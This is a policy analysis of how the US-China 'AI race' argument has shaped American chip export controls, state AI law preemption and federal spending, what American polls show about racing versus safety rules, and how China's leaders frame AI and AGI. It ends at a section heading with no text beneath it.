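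## What has the race argument changed in United States policy?

The race argument probably had its greatest effect in October 2022, when it helped persuade the Biden administration to restrict chip sales that American companies wanted to make. Its effect since then has been mixed. The Trump administration used the same argument to justify selling more chips, the Senate rejected it as a reason to block state AI laws, and much of the spending and construction that officials justify with it had other support.

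In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), R. David Edelman, who was a cyber diplomat in the Obama administration, says the "race" looks more like a justification added afterward than the motive for most US policy. He thinks competition is a more genuine motive in China.

Decisions that require officials to give something up are good evidence for testing this view, and so are cases where the race argument conflicts with something else that politicians want. Counting how often officials mention China can't test it, because anyone who already wants a policy can mention China without giving anything up.

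### Biden's reasons for restricting chips

American companies design the best chips for training frontier models, and the most advanced machines for making those chips come from the United States and a few allies. The US government could therefore slow Chinese AI by blocking sales to China. Officials who believed the first country to build AGI would gain permanent dominance had reason to give up a lot of sales for even a short delay.

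The controls that began in 2022 required licenses to send certain advanced chips to China, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have created a worldwide licensing system with different tiers of countries. It would also have restricted exports of some models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training.

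It is hard to argue that officials would have wanted these controls without the race argument, because American chipmakers lose customers under them, and Transformer reports that a trade association representing Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has resisted stricter ones. But an official who had never heard of AGI could still have wanted to keep the chips from the Chinese military. Belief in a race to AGI more likely explains why the controls also covered commercial buyers in China.

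Feith (2026), a former Trump administration official, argues in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* that U.S. chip export controls work and that computing power will probably decide the competition. Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as those of Huawei, China's leading chip designer. By one estimate he cites, Huawei will produce only 1 to 2 percent as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Chinese AI companies say a chip shortage is holding them back.

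Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, agrees in the podcast that the controls are slowing Chinese labs in the near term, but he thinks that over a longer period they give China a stronger incentive to build its own supply chain. Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and drones without facing comparable controls, so it would have sought self-reliance in chips anyway. This is a good answer to the claim that the controls created China's ambition, but not to the claim that they speed up its pursuit of self-reliance. A Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia has more reason to buy from Huawei, which can spend the money on better chips.

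### Trump's reasons for selling more

While he was the White House's AI czar, David Sacks argued that letting Chinese AI run on American chips was better than giving China a reason to build its own chips. On this view, selling chips to China takes revenue from Huawei and keeps Chinese developers dependent on American hardware.

The table shows how often policy changed direction. The dates come from ABC News, Feith, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

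| Date | Decision | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Biden administration requires licenses for advanced chips sold to China | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Trump administration blocks Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market | Tighter |
| May 2025 | It stops enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | It allows H20 sales | Looser |
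| December 2025 | Trump says Nvidia may sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the US government | Looser |
| January 2026 | The Commerce Department sets terms for reviewing H200 licenses case by case | Looser, with conditions |
| November 2026 | The Commerce Department restricts Chinese companies' remote use of chips in other countries | Tighter |

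Both administrations said the United States had to beat China in AI. That belief made chips a matter of national security and gave each president a reason to set policy on them. It also limited what people could say in public. Even Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who wants to sell widely, told senators in December 2026 that America "must win the global AI competition" and should always get the most advanced chips first (Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

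Officials who believed the United States was in a race with China still had to decide whether to sell it chips. That decision depends on how quickly Huawei could replace Nvidia, whether Chinese companies would stay dependent on American chips, and how soon AI will be powerful enough to matter. Someone who expects AGI in two years, for example, will care little about who sells the most chips in 2035.

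The race argument does not settle whether to restrict exports to China, so other motives can decide it. The administration blocked H20 sales, then allowed them three months later, in the same month that its AI Action Plan called for denying advanced computing power to foreign adversaries. The H200 decision followed Trump's October 2025 summit with Xi Jinping, and Trump said the two had discussed chips there. Feith also describes a rule that would have automatically extended restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by a restricted firm. The administration shelved it after the Chinese government threatened retaliation.

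These decisions suggest that trade relations sometimes mattered more than slowing Chinese AI, though someone could defend them as part of the same contest, since Chinese retaliation could have hurt American industry. The H200 decision had little immediate effect. As of April 2026, China had received none of the chips, perhaps partly because some Chinese officials wanted Chinese labs to use Huawei chips.

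### Where the chip rules stand in December 2026

Chinese companies still may not buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, but they have had several ways around the rules. Feith cites an estimate that smugglers brought computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022, into China through 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the computing power in China. Chinese companies can also rent time on chips that stay in other countries.

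The new rule on remote use took effect on November 19. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The threshold is roughly equivalent to 760 H100s, and operators must add up the chips in linked data centers. The rule also requires licenses for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts many American companies operating there. It formally removes most of Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, including the restriction on model weights.

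The timing of the rule fits Kingdon's account of policy windows better than it fits a steady response to Chinese competition. Officials had known about remote access for years. The Biden administration issued a restriction in its final days, and the Trump administration undid it without a replacement. Then a scandal broke over smuggled Nvidia chips and Huang's affair with a suspected Chinese spy. He has said that he did not believe she was a spy. He resigned, though he later returned. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) reports that the rule came out about a week after he resigned.

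The scandal was probably not the only cause, since Morrison Foerster says people had generally expected some of the changes. But something apparently overcame resistance inside the government. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release.

Congress may soon go further. Senator Jim Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's annual defense bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). On December 3, Senate Banking Committee Chairman Tim Scott agreed to attach the act and two other export-control bills to the final version. The act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws partly on a Bloomberg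 report. Congress had not passed the final bill as of December 4, but it has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

Scott questioned Huang at a public hearing the same day. Both described a race that America must win, but they drew different conclusions. Huang wanted the world to build its AI on American technology. Scott said the race was "not simply about market share" and that any door letting advanced chips into China "must be slammed shut". *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) also records Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, opposing chip sales to China while calling for limits on AI development in general. Her position shows that people can support export controls without wanting American companies to go faster.

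### State AI laws, where the argument lost

Andreessen Horowitz used its website about China taking the lead to oppose SB 1047, California's 2024 AI safety bill. The site urged Californians to contact their assembly members. The legislature still passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom later vetoed it.

Newsom's main stated objection was that the bill singled out large, expensive models regardless of how risky their uses were. He also had an economic reason to listen to AI companies, because many of them are in his state. The warnings about China may have made the veto easier to defend, but it is hard to show that they caused it. A year later he signed a weaker law on frontier models.

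Opponents of state regulation then tried to stop it nationally. In May 2025, the House passed a ten-year block on state AI laws in a large budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz, a leading supporter, said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" rather than adopt European-style rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) shows that companies' requests closely matched this argument. OpenAI told the White House that a patchwork of AI rules risked "undermining America's leadership position", and Google asked for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models.

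On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the block. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted for removal after a compromise collapsed. It was still a clear defeat, but doubts about the race did not cause it. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat who led the removal effort with the Republican Marsha Blackburn, had said at a hearing that May, "we want to win against China". Blackburn was worried about losing state laws that protect children and musicians. Both could want the United States to beat China and still doubt that a child safety law in Tennessee would prevent it.

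Supporters failed to get preemption into the annual defense bill later that year, so Trump acted without Congress. His December 2025 executive order described a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI. It created a group in the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome.

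But an executive order cannot override a state law. Only Congress or a court can, so most state AI laws remain enforceable until one of them does. States kept passing AI laws in 2026, although fewer states did so in the first half of the year than in the same period of 2025. The order may have discouraged some of them. Leading the Future, the super PAC network, was still campaigning for a single national set of rules in the midterms. The new Democratic majorities are unlikely to pass a law that blocks state rules without replacing them with strong federal ones.

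### The AI Action Plan and public money

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 brought together most of the administration's AI policies as ways to win the race. According to Transformer, the plan calls for removing regulatory barriers, discouraging state AI rules, building AI infrastructure faster, and getting the government, especially the military, to buy AI faster. It supports exporting American technology widely, but also calls for tighter controls on chip-making equipment and pressure on allies to adopt similar ones.

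The breadth of this list gives some support to Edelman's view. One item would remove references to misinformation, diversity programs and climate change from the government's voluntary guide to AI risks. The administration opposed such references across the government, and removing them does little to help the United States compete with China. But the plan also calls for research on understanding and controlling AI systems and for testing frontier models for national security risks, which suggests that a government can accept the race argument and still support safety work.

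**Military AI.** The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. During those years, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The request more than doubled, but the National Security Commission on AI had recommended a fivefold increase, which would have raised the 2021 figure to about $4 billion. More recent totals are hard to compare with these. For example, the $13.4 billion that the Pentagon requested for autonomous systems in fiscal 2026 includes drones and other vehicles.

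Fear of China probably helped these budgets grow, but the military had other reasons to want AI. Feith's own examples of a new kind of warfare are Israel's strikes on Iranian leaders and Ukraine's drone attack on Russian aircraft. Each could have persuaded military leaders to buy more AI, though neither involved China.

Trump launched the **Genesis Mission** by executive order in November 2025. The order says that America is in a race for global dominance in AI and compares the program in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. It directs the Energy Department to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models into one platform for research in areas such as fusion energy, biotechnology and new materials.

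The comparison reflects the program's presentation more than its budget, because an executive order can't provide new money without Congress. The Energy Department had already proposed a similar program, called FASST, under Biden in 2024, also citing international competition. The race argument therefore seems to have helped an existing proposal survive a change of president, which is a smaller effect than creating the program would have been.

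**Data centers.** Biden ordered agencies to make federal land available for AI data centers in January 2025. Trump replaced that order in July with one that speeds up federal permits for large data centers and the power plants and lines that supply them. Ryan Hass, who hosts the Brookings podcast, says the Trump administration often uses the race to explain why it is pushing to produce more energy and limiting AI regulation. But Trump had campaigned on producing more energy and loosening environmental rules, so he would probably have tried to do both even without a race. The race argument may matter more for Democrats such as Biden, whose party was less inclined to speed up large industrial projects.

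Federal permits also solve only part of the problem. Edelman points out that developers have announced far more data centers than they are on track to complete, and that there are long waits to connect new power supplies to the grid. An appeal to national competition did not stop hundreds of local governments from banning data centers, at least temporarily. Local communities bear the burdens of data centers, while any advantage over China would be spread across the whole country.

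### Antitrust and privacy

In about 2023, the AI Now Institute found that companies and their allies cited competition with China to oppose antitrust and privacy laws and to seek more public support for large-scale AI.

On antitrust, they argued that breaking up an American technology giant would help its Chinese rivals. In 2021, the trade association CCIA published a paper opposing four competition bills on national security grounds. One objection was that the bills would restrict mergers by American companies but not by their foreign rivals. Former senior defense officials then sent a similar letter, and *Politico* found that all 12 signers had ties to organizations funded by or linked to technology companies.

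An executive at the US Chamber of Commerce said in 2022 that a proposed federal privacy law could make American companies less competitive in a global race with China. A common form of this argument assumes that Chinese companies can use personal data as they like. The AI Now Institute notes that China had been adopting data protection laws, while the United States had no general federal privacy law. China had also enforced its antitrust laws against its tech giants Alibaba and Tencent.

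This is good evidence that companies used the argument, but weaker evidence that it worked. Congress did not pass the competition bills or the privacy bill, but most bills fail. The privacy bill stalled largely because California's leaders objected that it would override their state's stronger law. The Biden administration rejected the argument in its 2021 order on competition, which said that tolerating domestic monopolies was not the answer to foreign ones.

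### Abiri's case against deregulating to win

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, argues more broadly that if each country removes its safeguards because it fears the other will move faster, neither gains much of a lead and both become less safe. Abiri calls this "mutually assured deregulation", and uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that each month of extra speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight.

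The belief depends on three assumptions, and Abiri rejects all of them:

- **Speed produces a lasting lead.** Abiri replies that AI abilities spread too quickly. The performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months.
- **Removing rules makes companies faster.** Abiri replies that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and that environmental standards helped create the electric car companies Tesla and BYD.
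- **A country with fewer safeguards is more secure.** Abiri replies that it becomes more exposed to cyberattacks and misinformation, then to biological weapons designed with AI, and eventually to AGI that nobody can control.

Trump's cancellation of the 90-day review of frontier models in May 2026 is the clearest recent example in Abiri's favor. He gave the race as his reason for dropping this specific safety rule, though lobbying may also have influenced him.

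### Is a lead worth giving up some rules?

Defenders of light regulation have a better argument than the one Abiri attributes to them. They can argue that a lead over China has some security value and that some rules would reduce that lead, without claiming that speed is worth any risk.

The value of a lead is probably greater than Abiri's figures suggest. A small gap in test scores shows that Chinese models are nearly as good, but not how many copies China can run. If two countries had identical models, but one had enough chips to run a million copies and the other had enough for 20,000, the first could search far more software for flaws or run far more experiments. Feith's figures on chip production suggest that the American lead in computing power could outlast the lead in models, although smuggling and remote access reduce the computing lead.

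Some rules do slow developers, however. If American models are six months ahead, a 90-day review before each release could use up as much as half of that lead. The loss would be smaller if the company trained its next model during the review and the military got access immediately. A law that requires a company to publish a safety plan delays almost nothing. Abiri's examples don't show how much a particular AI rule would slow developers. As Abiri acknowledges, much of the research on regulation and innovation is about environmental rules. The effect of rules on car exhaust is a poor guide to the effect of holding back a model for three months.

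The defense is therefore reasonable against a long mandatory review, but weak against reporting requirements and even weaker against privacy or child safety laws that hardly affect frontier research. Its supporters often apply it to all of them. The ten-year block would have stopped states from enforcing many kinds of AI law, whether or not those laws slowed AI development.

Abiri and the AI Now Institute give too little attention to the regulation the race has produced. Export controls are probably the most demanding federal rules on any part of the AI industry. Feith sees no conflict between export controls and light regulation at home, but protecting a lead can require rules for American companies too. One bill he supports would make chipmakers add features for detecting smuggling. Another would set up a system to identify foreign companies that copy American models by sending them huge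 numbers of questions and training on the answers.

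## Do Americans accept the race argument?

Most Americans think it matters whether the United States leads in AI, but most do not want the country to hurry or go without safety rules in order to lead. This preference for caution is probably real, though its size is uncertain because many pollsters have worded the question in ways that make caution easy to choose.

### Leadership on its own

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults from June 22–28. Forty-three percent said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. Another 34 percent said it was somewhat important, and 22 percent said it was not too important or not at all important. Fifty-four percent of Republicans called it extremely or very important, compared with 34 percent of Democrats. The gap by age was larger,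 with 56 percent of people aged 65 and over giving one of those answers, compared with 26 percent of people under 30.

The research organization RAND found more enthusiasm in spring 2025, when it asked 2,000 Americans to rate the importance of US leadership in AI from 0 to 10. Thirty-seven percent gave it a 10, and 72 percent gave it at least a 6. Concern about China becoming the leader was almost identical, at 38 and 72 percent. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) concludes that the public gives "a resounding yes" to the idea that the country must win. RAND started the project itself and paid for it from its own income and donations. In another 2025 survey, Gallup found that 79 percent thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

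These results are closer than they look, because adding Pew's "somewhat important" answers to the top two brings the total to 77 percent, and a 6 on RAND's scale is only one step above the middle. About three-quarters of Americans therefore think leadership matters at least somewhat, and perhaps four in ten feel strongly about it.

None of these questions included a drawback or a competing goal, so the answers don't show that Americans want winning to be "a top national priority", as RAND also claims. When AP-NORC asked people in September 2026 to rate several aims for AI policy, respondents rated competing with China well below keeping AI under human control. Labow adds that answers on human control were similar across parties, but answers on competition with other countries differed.

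RAND also found that people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about Chinese leadership. RAND infers that many Americans want their country to lead because they see opportunities in the technology, while their worry about China comes from their broader view of that country. That worry did not stop DeepSeek's chatbot from becoming the most downloaded app in both major American app stores in early 2025.

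### Leadership with a price attached

On June 19–22, 2026, the communications firm Narrative Strategies (2026) asked 1,033 registered voters which of two statements was closer to their view. One favored moving quickly on AI so that the United States could "lead the world and secure its benefits", and the other favored moving carefully so that the country could "understand and manage its risks". Sixty-eight percent chose moving carefully and 25 percent chose moving quickly. Republicans chose moving carefully by 62 to 33 percent, and Democrats by 73 to 19.

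Neither statement mentioned China, but mentioning it does not seem to win most voters over to rapid development. In a December 2025 Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, about 8 in 10 favored a careful approach to AI development, and about 2 in 10 favored rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

The polling firm Change Research stated the trade-off more explicitly when it surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. Swartz (2026) reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead as a result. More Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, although they were less favorable than other voters. Swartz, the firm's head of product, gives no percentages for this question.

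*AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a seemingly similar poll from March 2026, in which support for AI guardrails and copyright protection was more common than the belief that America should lead China in technology. As described, these were separate opinions that one person could hold together, so the poll may not have asked respondents to choose between them.

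The table also includes two older polls. Gallup asked in a 2025 survey about keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. An AI Policy Institute poll, reported by TIME in 2024, compared a "careful controlled approach" with moving as fast as possible.

| Poll | Result | Who paid | Interest in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative Strategies, June 2026 | 68% carefully, 25% quickly | No client named | Unclear, because communications firms often poll for clients |
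| Swartz, April 2026 | Majority for stricter rules | No client named | Change Research sells access to its full data |
| Jones, March 2026 | Guardrails more popular than leading China | Human Artistry Campaign | Represents artists whose work AI threatens |
| Balara, December 2025 | About 80% careful, 20% rapid | Fox News | A news story; one Democratic and one Republican firm ran the poll |
| Gallup, 2025 | 80% for rules, even if slower | Special Competitive Studies Project | Wants the United States to stay ahead in technology |
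| TIME, June 2024 | 75% of each party for the careful approach | AI Policy Institute | Campaigns for more cautious AI development |

Gallup's result is especially persuasive because its partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, had little reason to want it. Eric Schmidt founded the project to continue the work of the national commission on AI that he had chaired.

The AI Policy Institute's result deserves much less weight. Its careful option involved keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, while its fast option had no comparable protection, so people could choose the careful option because they wanted to be tough on China.

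Campaigners tend to leave out such details. Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026) used the institute's poll to claim that Americans "Overwhelmingly Reject the Idea that Competition with China Justifies Leaving AI Unregulated". Public Citizen also cited Gallup's finding that 80 percent supported safety rules, but left out that 79 percent in the same survey wanted the United States to have the most advanced AI.

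### Why people give both answers

In those two Gallup figures, 79 percent want American AI to be more advanced and 80 percent want safety rules even if they slow development, so at least 59 percent must want both. People can want the United States to lead in AI without being willing to give up safety rules for it.

Change Research also found in March 2025 that a majority of voters wanted to keep America's lead and slow down Chinese AI, and that a majority wanted stricter rules at home even if American companies became less competitive.

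Policies such as export controls would satisfy both wishes, because they are meant to slow Chinese companies and do not require weaker safety rules for American ones. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 63 percent wanted to ban the export of powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China. Politicians who cite the race to justify restricting China are therefore probably closer to public opinion than those who cite it to block state AI laws.

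Military AI may be an exception to the preference for caution. Gallup found that support for developing AI-enabled weapons depended on whether other countries had developed them first. Competition seems to change what Americans will accept in this area, perhaps because the danger of falling behind is easier to imagine.

### What a forced choice can hide

A forced choice can reveal a preference that separate ratings hide, but it can also exaggerate it. Few people want to develop a powerful technology carelessly, and respondents can choose "carefully" without supporting any particular rule, so a voter who would accept two weeks of safety tests gives the same answer as one who wants to stop for five years.

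The question is also based on the assumption that caution would put the United States at a disadvantage. A respondent who thinks safety rules would barely slow American companies can choose the rules without feeling that they have given up the lead. A further problem with Swartz's question is that many Americans do not think their country has a lead.

A harder question would describe a specific rule and its likely effect on the American lead, such as a 90-day government review before each release that might cut a six-month lead in half. Support would probably be lower than 68 or 80 percent, though it might still be a majority. The polls in the table agree on the direction of opinion despite their different sponsors and wording, but they are a poor guide to how much delay Americans would tolerate.

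### Who do Americans think is ahead?

In Pew's June survey, 36 percent said China was more advanced in developing AI and 12 percent said the United States was. Another 18 percent thought the two were about equal, and 33 percent were not sure.

The 12 percent who said the United States was ahead are right about frontier models. As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. But Pew asked about developing AI in general, and some respondents may have been thinking of robots, where Chinese factories are far ahead. Others may have heard about cheap, capable Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4, which EMARKETER's *Americans doubt US AI leadership as China gains an edge in perception* mentions. Chatbot users were more likely than nonusers to say the United States was ahead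 (16 to 9 percent), but 36 percent of each group said China was.

Many Americans already doubted their country's leadership in AI in 2025. In Gallup's survey that year, 22 percent said the United States was falling behind other countries in AI and 12 percent said it was moving ahead. Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025) reports that 15 percent were confident the country would have the most advanced AI in ten years. In 1965, nearly half thought it was ahead of Russia in space. The two results are only loosely comparable, because predicting who will lead in ten years is harder than judging who leads now.

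Even before ChatGPT, Americans rated China's AI research slightly higher than their own country's. In a survey described in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 Center for the Governance of AI report by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, about half of the respondents rated American AI research and the rest rated China's. Forty-six percent of the first group called American research above average or the best in the world, and 53 percent of the second group said the same of Chinese research.

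Pew's results suggest that believing China is ahead does not by itself create much urgency, so politicians' warnings that America is losing may do little to make people want to race. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think China was ahead (43 to 30 percent) but less likely to think American leadership was very important. Women differed from men in the same way. These are group averages, so they cannot show how an individual would react to learning that China was ahead.

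### An early experiment

Zhang and Dafoe also tested whether arguments about an arms race change people's minds. All 2,000 respondents first read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning, with the United States and China spending billions of dollars on AI for surveillance, weapons and cyber operations. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of four groups:

- The control group read nothing more.
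- The nationalism group read that the United States should invest much more to stay ahead, along with a leaked memo comparing China's efforts to the Manhattan Project.
- The war-risks group read that racing could lead to catastrophic accidents, including nuclear escalation, and that Elon Musk thought competition over AI was the most likely cause of a third world war.
- The common-humanity group read the same warning about accidents, but with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about AI's dangers and its potential to do good.

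Everyone then said how much they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages. The table shows the share who agreed, calculated from the answers in the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B*.

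| Group | Invest more in military AI | Cooperate with China |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 49% | 49% |
| Nationalism | 48% | 46% |
| War risks | 46% | 50% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 51% |

The messages changed opinions very little. The nationalism message, the closest to today's race argument, did not raise support for military investment. Only the war-risks message had a statistically significant effect, and it lowered support.

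The share who agreed fell by only 3 percentage points, while the share who disagreed rose from 14 to 20 percent. Zhang and Dafoe describe this as a 27 percent decrease in agreement, probably referring to the average score on a scale from −2 to 2, which fell from about 0.6 to 0.4.

Even that effect may be due to chance. The common-humanity group read the same warning about accidents, but its support for investment did not fall. The study also made six comparisons with the control group (three messages and two statements). If no message had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5 percent threshold would still be about one in four.

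Respondents' views on the two statements were almost unrelated. Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C* gives a correlation of −0.05, so knowing that someone wanted more military AI said almost nothing about whether they wanted cooperation. The later polls found something similar about leadership and safety rules, which many Americans also support together. (One of the experiment's funders was Good Ventures, a foundation closely tied to Coefficient Giving, according to the funding note in Zhang and Dafoe's report and the foundation's well-known links. Its focus on catastrophic risks does not explain why most of the warnings failed.)

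The experiment cannot show how the race frame affects opinion, because the control group had also read about an arms race. It tested only whether adding another argument made a difference. Schiff and Schiff's later experiment with state legislators' offices included a story about competition with China, but it measured engagement, not what the legislators wanted done.

A more direct test would randomly assign half of a new sample to read Narrative Strategies' two original statements, and the other half to read a version in which moving quickly is necessary to beat China. A large enough difference in the answers could then be attributed to the mention of China.

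## What do China's leaders want from AI, and what pressures act on them?

China's leaders mainly want AI to make the economy more productive, to run on Chinese technology, and to stay under the Communist Party's control. They occasionally mention AGI as something for researchers to explore, but as of early December 2026 there was no public sign of a state program to build it as fast as possible. The most visible pressure on them is fear of unemployment, which the central government addressed in a detailed policy document issued in October 2026.

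### How leaders signal their priorities

Outsiders rarely learn what senior Chinese officials tell each other about AI, so most of the evidence comes from texts the leadership chooses to publish. These texts vary widely in how much they require of officials.

In a Politburo study session, an expert briefs the Communist Party's roughly two dozen most senior officials, and President Xi Jinping gives a speech. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute explains in DigiChina's *Forum* on the April 2025 session that Xi also uses the sessions to tell companies and the bureaucracy what he prefers. The choice of topics is a rough measure of the leaders' attention, though a session does not itself provide money or set deadlines. By this measure, AI has had less attention than we might expect. People's Daily Online's official list, *二十届中央政治局集体学习*, has 24 sessions between October 2022 and April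 2026, and only one was about AI. Sessions on employment (May 2024) and future industries (January 2026) were related to it, while others covered religion, border defense and disaster relief.

A Five-Year Plan has more practical effect. It influences budgets, regulators' agendas and what officials get rewarded for, according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing-based organization Concordia AI. The premier's Government Work Report is narrower, reviewing the past year and setting priorities for the next. The State Council, China's cabinet, then issues "opinions", which are instructions that ministries and local governments must turn into their own plans.

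### From research field to economic tool

The 2017 plan that alarmed Washington treated AI as a research field and an industry. In October 2018, at the first study session on AI, Xi called AI a strategic lever for winning the initiative in global technological competition and urged scientists to explore its uncharted areas.

The second session came in April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released R1. Xi again asked for advances in basic theory, and for chips and software that China could control itself. The biggest change was that he called AI's risks "unprecedented", which Chinese leaders had not done before. He also asked for systems to monitor AI, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies. Helen Toner of CSET was more struck that the official account did not mention large language models, AI agents or AGI. The invited expert, Zheng Nanning, came from an older branch of the field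 that works on computer vision.

AI Plus, the national program for putting AI to use, followed in August 2025. It targets 70 percent "penetration" of AI devices, agents and applications by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Arcesati notes in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that some observers read these numbers as guidance to officials and companies on where to direct their efforts, rather than as real targets.

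The 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026 moved AI to the center of economic policy. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) on the plan, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counts 52 mentions of AI, compared with six in the previous plan. Concordia AI counts 30, presumably by a different method. The earlier plan treated AI mainly as a research frontier. The new one puts domestic chips, computing power and data first, followed by the use of AI in factories, laboratories, hospitals and government offices. The head of the state planning agency projected that AI-related industries would produce more than 10 trillion yuan (about $1.4 trillion) by 2030.

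Officials wrote the plan before Anthropic announced Mythos and before AI settled several famous mathematical problems. If those events had changed the leaders' minds about AGI, we would expect some trace of it in statements from the second half of 2026.

There is little sign of such a change. On July 17, Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a speech in which, according to Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), he asked how people should get along with thinking machines. In the Chinese text, he calls for AI to transform every industry and never uses the Chinese term for AGI. He does address one of the main worries about AGI, saying that AI must always remain under human control and that the faster the technology develops, the more promptly governments must improve their safeguards against losing control of it.

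Two weeks later, the Politburo met to set economic policy for the rest of the year. According to People's Daily (2026), it gave instructions to carry out AI Plus in depth, develop new forms of the "intelligent economy" and improve AI governance. In Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), published on December 1, a planning official promised AI projects in mining, work at heights and disaster response.

Xi also wants China to have a leading role in setting international rules. The day before his speech, 29 countries signed an agreement to create a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. China Daily's *Xi calls for equitable AI governance* (2026) reports that he offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and an AI system for weather warnings.

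### One term, two translations

The Chinese term at the center of the dispute over AGI is 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). *Tongyong* means "general" or "general-purpose", and *rengong zhineng* means "artificial intelligence", so the term can mean either artificial general intelligence or AI that has many uses. A chatbot that drafts letters, translates and writes code already fits the second meaning, although it may be far from matching people across most mental tasks.

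Specialists have translated the same phrase from the 15th Five-Year Plan in three ways. Concordia AI translates it as "exploring pathways towards AGI development". The consulting firm Trivium China, in *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, uses "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The writer Johanna Costigan, in the DigiChina forum, refers to pathways toward "general-purpose AI". She argues that the Chinese term describes what a tool can be used for, while American definitions of AGI usually compare a system with human intelligence.

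Costigan's reading does not fit every use of the term. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020, has 通用人工智能 in its Chinese name and aims to build agents with core human mental abilities, which is close to the American idea of AGI. By contrast, a 2023 competition for *applications* of 通用人工智能, which Anhui province co-hosted, was probably about using existing general-purpose models.

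The table shows where the term appears in the main national texts.

| Date | Text or meeting | Does it use 通用人工智能? |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | New Generation AI Development Plan | Yes, in one research topic |
| October 2018 | Politburo study session | No |
| April 2023 | Politburo meeting on the economy | Yes, briefly |
| April 2025 | Politburo study session | No |
| August 2025 | AI Plus opinions | Apparently not |
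| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | Yes, as something to "explore" |
| March 2026 | Government Work Report | No |
| July 2026 | Xi's speech in Shanghai | No |
| July 2026 | Politburo meeting on the economy | Not in its instructions on AI |

Even in context, the 2017 research topic could mean either mathematical models *of* artificial general intelligence or general-purpose mathematical models *for* AI. That ambiguity may be why Trivium China calls the 2026 plan the first major national policy document to refer explicitly to AGI, although the same six Chinese characters appear in the 2017 document.

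In 2023, the Politburo briefly mentioned 通用人工智能 (literally "general artificial intelligence") at a regular meeting on the economy. It said that China should attach importance to developing this technology, create an environment for innovation and guard against risks. Concordia AI places the statement at a study session, but the official list has no session on AI that year. The meeting took place five months after the release of ChatGPT, when Chinese companies were rushing to build chatbots, so the leaders may have meant the kind of model behind ChatGPT rather than human-level AI.

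### The case that AGI is central

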